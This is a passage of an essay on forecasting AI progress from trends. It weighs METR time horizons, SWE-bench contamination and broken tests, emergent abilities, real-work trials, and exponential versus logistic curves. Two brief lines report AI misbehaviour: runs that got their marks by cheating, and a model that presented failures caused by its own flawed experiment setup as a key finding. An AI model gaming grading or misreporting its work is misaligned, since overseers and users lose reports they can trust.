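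Lienhard also extended a trend that did not hold. He noticed that newer technologies improved faster than older ones, and calculated that if this continued, devices invented in 1979 should improve about five million times over in a decade. Researchers developed the lithium-ion battery over the following years, and the energy it stores per kilogram has taken decades to increase a few times over. Lienhard's explanation was that since the 1830s, advances in technology had been speeding up further advances, helped by research laboratories. That explains why progress sped up, but not why it should keep speeding up at the same pace in every new invention.

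*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects to Norton's view, arguing that the main disputes about induction are over what standards an inference should meet, and that facts about the subject cannot settle those disputes. This seems partly right, since two people may agree about everything that drives a trend and still differ over how much evidence they need before relying on it. An older worry is that people also learn the licensing facts by induction, which leads back to Hume's problem. Neither objection makes it less useful in practice to ask what a trend depends on, since most arguments about progress go wrong much earlier, when nobody has asked this.

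### Predicting a rate without predicting the discoveries

Some philosophers think such forecasts are hopeless when progress depends on new ideas. Karl Popper gave the best-known argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on such discoveries. The physicist David Deutsch took up the theme in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls attempts to foresee the unknowable "prophecy". He points out that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they had no view on how likely either was.

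Progress can follow a regular rate even when nobody can foresee the discoveries behind it, much as an insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. For example, the coldest temperature that people could produce fell from 233 kelvin (−40°C) in 1860 to 82 kelvin in 1877, 20 kelvin in 1898 and 4.2 kelvin in 1908, when Heike Kamerlingh Onnes liquefied helium, an element nobody knew existed in 1860. Lienhard measured progress by the inverse of the temperature, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero, and found that it rose about 21-fold every thirty years with little deviation. Mechanical clocks improved even more steadily in one respect, their accuracy roughly doubling every thirty years for five centuries.

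This answers Popper only in part, because Lienhard drew his lines in hindsight and looked for technologies that people were motivated to improve and that had not yet reached physical limits. Nobody in 1860 could have known that refrigeration would be one of the steady cases. Popper accepted that trends exist, but he objected that people treat them as laws and forget that they depend on conditions. A trend that has lasted for centuries may therefore change within a decade. Norton makes a similar point, and the airspeed record supports it.

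Popper's argument also undermines claims of impossibility at least as much as claims of inevitability. If nobody can know what researchers will discover, nobody can know that they will never discover a way to the goal, unless something like a law of physics rules it out. Deutsch draws roughly this conclusion and holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature permit, given the right knowledge. He accepts that they could reach the goal but rejects forecasts that they will reach it on schedule.

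### One method or many

In AI, the trend within one method is the improvement of large language models, and the envelope trend is the best performance of any AI system over time. Predicting that language models will reach AGI means extending the language-model trend. The broader prediction that some AI system will reach AGI can rest on the envelope trend, but it also requires a reason to expect a new method if language models stall.

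The line between the two is blurry. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main steps towards today's systems: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. A plot of language models' progress since 2019 therefore already spans at least two of these changes.

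In his essay, Scott Alexander argues that the distinction may not matter much to a forecaster. In the past, when one method stopped turning more computing power into better results, new methods let progress continue. Language models are still improving this way, so the leading companies have little reason to pursue anything else. If that stopped, the companies would spend a few months trying alternatives they already had, then continue from where they left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that to building up scale, which nobody would have to repeat because the data centres would already exist. So the best forecast is to extend the current trend even if language models can't reach the goal, because a new method will most likely start where their progress stalls and improve at the same rate. He also estimates how long a new method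 might take to appear.

Nothing guarantees that a replacement technology will appear on time, or at all. Balloonists went from 84 feet in October 1783 to 9,000 feet on 1 December, but progress was then very slow for more than a century, until fliers had breathing equipment. For airspeed, rockets and more advanced ramjets existed, but governments chose not to build a crewed successor. Alexander's argument depends on both a workable idea and somebody willing to pay for it.

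For now, investors and companies are willing to fund the search for new designs. Transformer reports that three companies working on alternatives, AMI Labs, World Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, have each raised about a billion dollars or more, and that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. This makes a long gap less likely than it was for aircraft. It also suggests that Alexander is wrong to think the search will begin only after progress stalls, which would strengthen the rest of the argument.

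The transport record gives less support to the idea that a new method starts where the old one stops. The "Rocket" locomotive was slower than a galloping horse. The Wright brothers flew at 39.5 mph two years after an electric locomotive had passed 130 mph. Aircraft then improved much faster than land vehicles, but overtook them only after the First World War. The envelope looks smooth because people developed each new technology while the old one still led.

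In AI, the alternatives to language models seem to be in a similar position. The head of one company building world models told Transformer that they are roughly where language models were in 2019, at the time of GPT-2, and the video they need is harder to collect than text. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, summarising an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes, wrote that a system that keeps learning in use would need to be trained for that from the start. If so, a new method couldn't simply build on a finished language model. Computing power and expertise would carry over, so catching up could still be quick. But if language models stall before one of the alternatives has matured, a pause of only a few months looks optimistic.

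### New skills or better skills

Michael Dickens thinks people often extend the wrong trend in another way, by assuming that AI will get better at what it already does, such as writing code, but will never learn what it can't do yet. In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static*, published on his blog Philosophical Multicore in August 2026, he argues that the trend to extend is AI's gain of new skills. In 2021 AI could not do arithmetic reliably and could write only short snippets of working code. By 2025 it was writing programs on its own. In the summer of 2025 it could help with mathematics homework but could not do original research, and a year later it was settling century-old conjectures every week. Dickens concludes that extending the trend correctly means expecting AI to soon learn to do the things it is now bad at.

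We can test each rule by applying it at an earlier date. Someone who assumed in 2021 that AI would gain no new skills would have been wrong about programming, and someone who assumed the same in the summer of 2025 would have been wrong about mathematics within a year.

The opposite rule, that AI soon learns whatever it is bad at, has a mixed record. Transformer lists several things that language models still could not do well in 2026: drive a car, learn from as little experience as a person needs, work dependably through long tasks with many steps, and handle open-ended situations with no clear right answer. Dickens's examples are all skills that AI did gain. To measure how fast AI gains the skills it lacks, somebody would have to list them in advance and count how many remained each year.

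Such a count would run into Goodman's problem. Going from code snippets to whole programs, or from arithmetic to research mathematics, could count as a new skill or as an improvement in an old one. Someone could therefore make the count rise by dividing skills finely or keep it flat by dividing them broadly.

It helps more to ask what produced the new skills. Language models learned to write and converse from human text, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks contributed much to their more recent gains in coding and mathematics. Where a skill has plenty of recorded examples or checkable results, we have good reason to expect AI to acquire it. The case is weaker for strategic planning, where results take years and are hard to judge, and for the manual trades, where few recordings exist. Dickens says he would not be surprised if robots were better electricians than the best humans by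 2029, but success in mathematics is weak evidence for that.

These obstacles can also change. According to Transformer, companies now pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry, to create the missing recordings. If robots trained on those videos learn household work about as readily as language models learned to write, Dickens's extrapolation will have much better support for manual skills than it has now.

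## Check that the measure bears on the goal

Anyone who argues that progress will reach a goal must assume that anything scoring above a certain level on the chosen measure has reached it. A score can keep rising without bringing the goal nearer, as when students memorise past exam answers instead of learning the subject. A goal can also look hopeless on one measure until shortly before somebody reaches it. Knowing how people produce the score helps in judging which of these might be happening.

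### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure in the dispute over AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit, introduced it in March 2025. It is easier to understand than a benchmark score of 60%, because most people have some idea of what four hours' work is like.

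METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity work that a program can mark. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

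An AI system then attempts each task six times without help. METR's staff check for runs in which it got the marks by cheating. They ignore how long the system took, which is usually several times less than a person would need. Finally, they fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success, *p*, to the human time in minutes, *t*:

> log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same curve gives 80% success on 26-minute tasks and 99% on 38-second tasks, so a system with a two-hour time horizon might be highly reliable only on tasks that take people under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, partly because it would need many more very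 short tasks to measure them.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success wasn't 50% on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently makes some of these tasks much harder for it.

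METR cautions that its time horizon doesn't measure how long an AI system can work by itself, and that a time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do any job for a day. The people METR timed had never seen the projects before, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer, not with someone who knows the code. Most jobs also involve other people and produce results that a program can't score. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

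How much we can learn from a rising time horizon therefore depends on the goal. If the goal is software that passes well-specified tests, the time horizon measures progress almost directly. If the goal is to replace software engineers, we also need to know how much of their work resembles METR's tasks. For AGI, we need to know that about nearly everything people do.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

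METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with human time. It rises steadily over most of the range, but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes.

A system that becomes good enough for the two-minute tasks will therefore soon manage many of the half-hour ones too, so a small gain in ability doubles its time horizon almost four times. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

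Their curve was better than the straight-line version at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to, on all twelve of the scores they used. Much of the improvement came from six systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the trend's earlier values more than its latest ones.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of AI systems' ability at this kind of task, and the conversion into human time is the weaker part. That weakness matters for goals stated in human time, such as a month of programming. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that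 difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levels off again, AI could go from day-long to month-long tasks surprisingly fast, but if it rises steeply, that could take much longer than the chart suggests.

They offer a checklist for any measure that puts AI ability on a human scale. In slightly simpler words, it asks:

1. Do the tasks represent the real ones that people care about?
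2. Do a single number for each task's difficulty and a single number for each system's ability explain the results well?
3. Does the human scale mean the same thing for every task, and did somebody measure it accurately?
4. Does a task's place on the scale predict whether AI will succeed at it?
5. Do equal steps along the scale mean equal gains in ability?

Nguyen and Fithian tested only prediction and equal steps, and assumed that the other answers were yes. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people predicts AI's success well overall. But Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time had little to do with AI's success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A forecaster would learn very little about work like that from "a four-hour time horizon".

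A measure can also become unreliable when systems pass nearly all of its tasks. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. When the best systems pass nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. A value of 20 hours would then be good evidence that the tasks are too easy for a system, but poor evidence that it is better than a system with a value of 17. Mythos was also the last system on the chart, but because the measure had reached its limit, the lack of later points is not evidence that AI progress stalled.

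### Flawed tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, and for more than a year most AI companies reported their scores on it. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a change that must pass hidden tests.

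Over six months, the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a check on whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. A forecaster who looked only at the scores could easily have concluded that AI was reaching its limits as a programmer.

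In one problem, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug and the tests check for three. Flaws of this kind push scores down. They affected about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best reported score was less than three points below that, and much of the apparent slowdown may have come from the test. (The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, since OpenAI deliberately chose problems that o3 found hard.)

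OpenAI also found contamination, which raises scores because models have seen the problems or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. When OpenAI tested models from three companies for contamination, all could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems.

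Nobody can say how far the two biases cancel out, and they affect the trend differently. The test's faults are the same for every model, so they mainly flatten the curve near the top. But later models may have been trained on more of the answers, which would make the curve steeper. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the problems and stopped reporting the score.

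OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. Over eight months, the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of that set too. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 of its 731 public tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed unstated requirements, or the tests may have been too lax to fail incomplete solutions. Still, bad tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if all 249 bad tasks had gone from fail to pass for the wrong reasons, they would account for only 34 of the 57 points. OpenAI found less contamination in this set than in the older one, so a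 good part of the remaining 23 points is probably real improvement.

| Flaw | What it does | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't mention | Correct solutions fail | Too low |
| Instructions omit or contradict what the tests require | Models build the wrong thing | Too low |
| Tests check only part of what the task asks for | Incomplete solutions pass | Too high |
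| Models saw the problems or answers in training | Models can remember instead of working it out | Too high |

The same benchmark had both contamination, which people who expect AI to stall tend to bring up, and broken tests, which people who expect progress to continue tend to bring up. Finding one flaw is therefore no reason to stop looking for others.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

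*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply only in versions with about 13 billion parameters or more. If abilities arrive this way, a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the next model from a flat line at zero.

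Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied a year later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates the jump. An all-or-nothing score gives a sum with one wrong digit the same mark as nonsense. When they scored the same kind of arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large benchmark appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

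Someone who needs the right total will still find the jump real, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to them. What the reply showed is that a finer measure could have given warning of it. The same thing happens in any task with many steps that all have to go right. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ:

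| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 60% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

When per-step accuracy on a 50-step task rises from 80% to 90%, an observer who records only finished tasks sees almost no progress. When it rises from 90% to 99%, success on the whole task increases from about 0.5% to about 60%. An observer who tracks single steps sees the errors fall by a factor of ten and can predict the effect on the whole task, much as Fermi's team could predict from the neutron count when their pile would go critical.

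Progress in single steps can also mislead in the other direction. If a goal takes 1,000 steps and every step must be right, a system with 99% accuracy per step succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts. A system with 90% accuracy is much further from the goal, even though it sounds nearly finished. Judging how near the goal is requires knowing roughly how many steps it takes and how many mistakes it tolerates.

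Real errors are not independent, either. A programmer or an AI system that tests its work can catch a mistake and go back, which makes long tasks easier than the table implies. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models became more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. The table is therefore better for seeing why success can come late and fast than for calculating a date.

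A smooth measure doesn't always exist. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined published attempts to predict larger models' performance at particular tasks from the results of smaller models. It reports that performance followed a simple predictable line in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. So a steady rise in some general measure of model quality doesn't guarantee a steady rise at the task somebody cares about, and a long run of failures at that task doesn't show that the next model will fail.

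### From benchmarks to real work

The most direct way to check a measure is to compare it with the work it is supposed to represent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this by having six models attempt 11 tasks from its own work, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and data-centre analysis (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee would have, and got one attempt at each task with no human help.

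The two leading models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected each task or sent it back for revision. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the staff's work, since the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

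Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none of six models met the standard for employees. Two of them were at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a top ranking on the index doesn't show that a model can do this work unaided. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. In the October test, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks that required judgement.

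This is a small test at one organisation whose staff write about AI for a living. Larger bodies of evidence also show a gap, though it is closing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents succeeded on 23% of its own research tasks that take people two to four hours in March, and on 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. So even in October, the agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's chart had already reached its 16-hour limit in May. Success also varied widely by the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

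The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design, for which clients had paid a total of $144,000. Human evaluators judge whether an AI system's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026 the best result had risen from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. The best system still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six.

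The index needed human evaluators. A cheaper AI judge ranked the models correctly but scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high, which would have badly overstated how close the models were to the goal. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model it produced was flawed. Catching this required opening the file in the proper software, which AI systems are still bad at.

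This gap doesn't show that AI will never be able to do the work. Epoch dropped basic charts from its October test because an Anthropic model could now make an acceptable one in one try most of the time, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch has partly automated that step. AI may become able to do other tasks quite abruptly, for the same reason that success on a 50-step task rises abruptly. If a piece of work has to meet 20 independent requirements, a model that meets each of them 65% of the time will get all 20 right about once in 5,500 attempts. At 97%, it will succeed more than half the time. An employer who wants some warning of such a jump should record which requirements each attempt missed, as well as whether the work was good enough to use.

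## Extend the trend and state its error

After choosing a trend and a measure, a forecaster must decide what shape the trend will take and estimate how wrong the forecast might be. In arguments about AI, the choice is usually between an exponential curve, which keeps rising, and a logistic curve, which levels off. People who expect a stall often say that every exponential eventually becomes logistic. They are probably right, since nothing physical grows forever, but that isn't enough to predict when growth will level off.

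### Exponential and logistic curves

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every D years, then

> x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/D)

A logistic curve has a ceiling, L, and a turning point, t*:

> x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t*)))

Here *r* sets how fast the quantity grows at the start. At the turning point it has reached half its ceiling, and after that each year's gain is smaller than the last.

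Long before the turning point, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is almost equal to the exponential L × e^(−rt*) × e^(rt). A forecaster can estimate L × e^(−rt*) from early data, but a low ceiling with an early turning point can give the same value as a high ceiling with a late one.

For example, suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first roughly double every year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of a million:

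| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,857 | 1,048,576 |

After five years the first two curves differ by about 3%, although one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. If the measurements are off by 10% either way, nobody can tell which curve they follow. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will still give a ceiling, but slightly different errors would have given a very different one.

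A forecaster who knows the ceiling from another source can forecast much better. In an epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease limits the total number of cases, so a logistic curve can be useful from early on.

Without such knowledge, looking at the growth rate helps. On a logistic curve, a quantity x with ceiling L grows at a proportional rate of r × (1 − x/L). This rate has fallen by a tenth when x reaches a tenth of L, and by half at the turning point. Doubling times should therefore get noticeably longer well before the curve looks flat.

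### How far off past extrapolations were

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a simple extrapolation should be and checked the answer against historical data. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after a year of unexpectedly high cost, the trend continues from that higher level instead of returning to the old line.

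To forecast *t* years ahead, they took the latest value and added *t* times the average yearly change over the last *m* years. This can go wrong because new shocks arrive each year, which contributes *t* to the squared error. It can also go wrong because *m* years of data give only a rough estimate of the drift, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which contributes *t*²/*m*. The typical error in the logarithm is therefore about

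> K × √(t + t²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The same formula works for performance as for cost.

Suppose a machine's performance has doubled every year for eight years, with K = 0.3, and we want to forecast its performance five years from now. The central forecast is a 2⁵, or 32-fold, improvement. The error is 0.3 × √(5 + 25/8), or about 0.86 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of 2.35 either way. The one-standard-deviation range, which should contain the result about two thirds of the time, is therefore 14-fold to 75-fold.

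The date on which the machine reaches a 32-fold improvement is much less uncertain than the level of improvement at a given time. Each doubling adds 0.69 to the logarithm and takes a year, so an error of 0.86 in the logarithm shifts the date by about 1.2 years. When a trend is fast, even a large error in the level changes the date only slightly, provided that the trend continues.

Farmer and Lafond had cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. They kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. From each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

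The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tended to come in runs, as did bad years, and when Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. In the invented example, doubling the squared error widens the range to between about 10-fold and 107-fold and increases the error in the date to about 1.7 years.

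Extrapolated forecasts showed no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The test was easier than real forecasting, though. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at the whole record, including the years they were about to forecast. The 13 they dropped included American nuclear power, whose costs mostly rose. Someone choosing a promising technology in advance can't exclude those that will fail to improve.

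A better theory of what drives costs down may not make forecasts much more accurate. One popular theory is that producers learn by producing, so costs should depend on how much they have made and not on the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used past data to compare forecasts based on cumulative production with forecasts based on the date, and found that those based on production were only slightly better. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed badly in the same direction.

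### A turning point in June 2025?

METR's chart of time horizons (the length of task an AI system completes half the time) shows the best-known exponential trend in AI. In its original study, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data supported a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth.

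They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models in METR's data that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also considered logistic curves, but put the turning point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling of their curve, but we can estimate it from the date of the turning point, when a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. METR gave a time horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve passes near these two models, its ceiling must be around 200 minutes.

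Ge and colleagues' evidence for the logistic curve was its close fit, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. METR's data are in minutes, so these correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm.

Which errors count most in a fit depends on whether they are measured in minutes or in logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts one minute for a model whose time horizon is two seconds, and 190 minutes for a model whose time horizon is 170 minutes. The first prediction is too high by a factor of 30 but adds less than 1 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, while the second is only 12% too high and adds 400. In logarithms, the first squared error is more than 900 times as large as the second.

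A fit to raw minutes depends almost entirely on the few most recent models. Fitting the logarithms seems better for testing whether growth is exponential, because exponential growth means a constant ratio over equal periods, and METR's measurement errors are also roughly proportional to the time measured. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. A curve with three adjustable numbers that comes within about 5 minutes of such uncertain measurements is probably fitting some of the noise.

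The more interesting part of the paper is a model with two components. Ge and colleagues suggest that a language model's ability is the product of its basic ability, which comes from data and size, and a boost from training it to reason step by step:

> time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve, and the γs set how much each contributes. When developers started training models to reason in 2024, reasoning began to climb just as base ability was flattening, so their product kept rising steeply. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. A series of such components can look like one long exponential while new ones keep arriving, but progress levels off after the last one.

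This gives a reason to expect a plateau, which a curve alone can't do. It also turns the dispute into one about whether researchers will find another improvement as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say they can't answer that from their data.

They also acknowledge that they judged every curve on the data they had fitted it to, and that their two-component model has more adjustable numbers than METR's line, so it would fit better even if it were no closer to the truth. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the curves had different aims. They did not test the assumption that the components multiply, and they say continued exponential growth is plausible. The later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still says that the goal is not to make a rigorous forecast.

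### METR's case and the later measurements

METR gives two reasons for using an exponential. It fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date). METR also saw no sign of growth slowing, and without such a sign, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off.

The doubling times support METR on this. If time horizons had been approaching a turning point in June 2025, they should have been taking longer and longer to double. METR recalculated them in early 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and found the opposite:

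| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17-fold |

The table also leaves it unclear which exponential to extend, and the choice of starting date can affect a forecast more than all the noise in the measurements. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 320 minutes on the enlarged set. A year later, the forecast would be about 19 hours at the growth rate since 2019, 37 hours at the rate since 2023 and 90 hours at the rate since 2024. After two years, the highest forecast would be more than 20 times the lowest.

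Before the paper came out, METR had already published an estimate above the logistic curve's ceiling of a little over three hours. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reproduces METR's announcement from December 2025. The model isn't among the 15 that Ge and colleagues used. However, the estimate's 95% confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this model alone could not rule out the ceiling.

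On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart. METR later found a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated recent results by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the corrected value for Opus 4.6 as 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR researcher David Rein saying that the measurement is extremely noisy.

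Other reasonable choices would have lowered the figure further. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, and different curve shapes reduce it by up to 35%. Some older models also scored higher on the enlarged set of tasks, up to 55% higher for GPT-5. A ceiling of 200 minutes on the old tasks might therefore be equivalent to about five hours on the new ones, which is at the bottom of the interval. The fitted ceiling was very probably too low, but this one result was weaker evidence of that than it appears from the headline figure of 12 hours.

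Results from later in 2026 leave much less room for doubt. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, which add tasks that take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is more than ten times the ceiling of the logistic curve and close to what we would have predicted by starting from Opus 4.5 and applying the growth rate since 2023.

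The two-component model has lasted longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026. Extending that trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six hours for that month. Because the reasoning component was already past its halfway point, the total could at most roughly double again, to perhaps 12 hours. This forecast also seems to have been too low by a factor of three or more, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

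These results refute the turning points and ceilings that Ge and colleagues calculated, but not a logistic curve with a much higher ceiling, which would look just like an exponential so far. They also don't refute the claim that progress will flatten if researchers stop finding large improvements, since nobody has seen what happens when they stop.

### The slope is more reliable than the level

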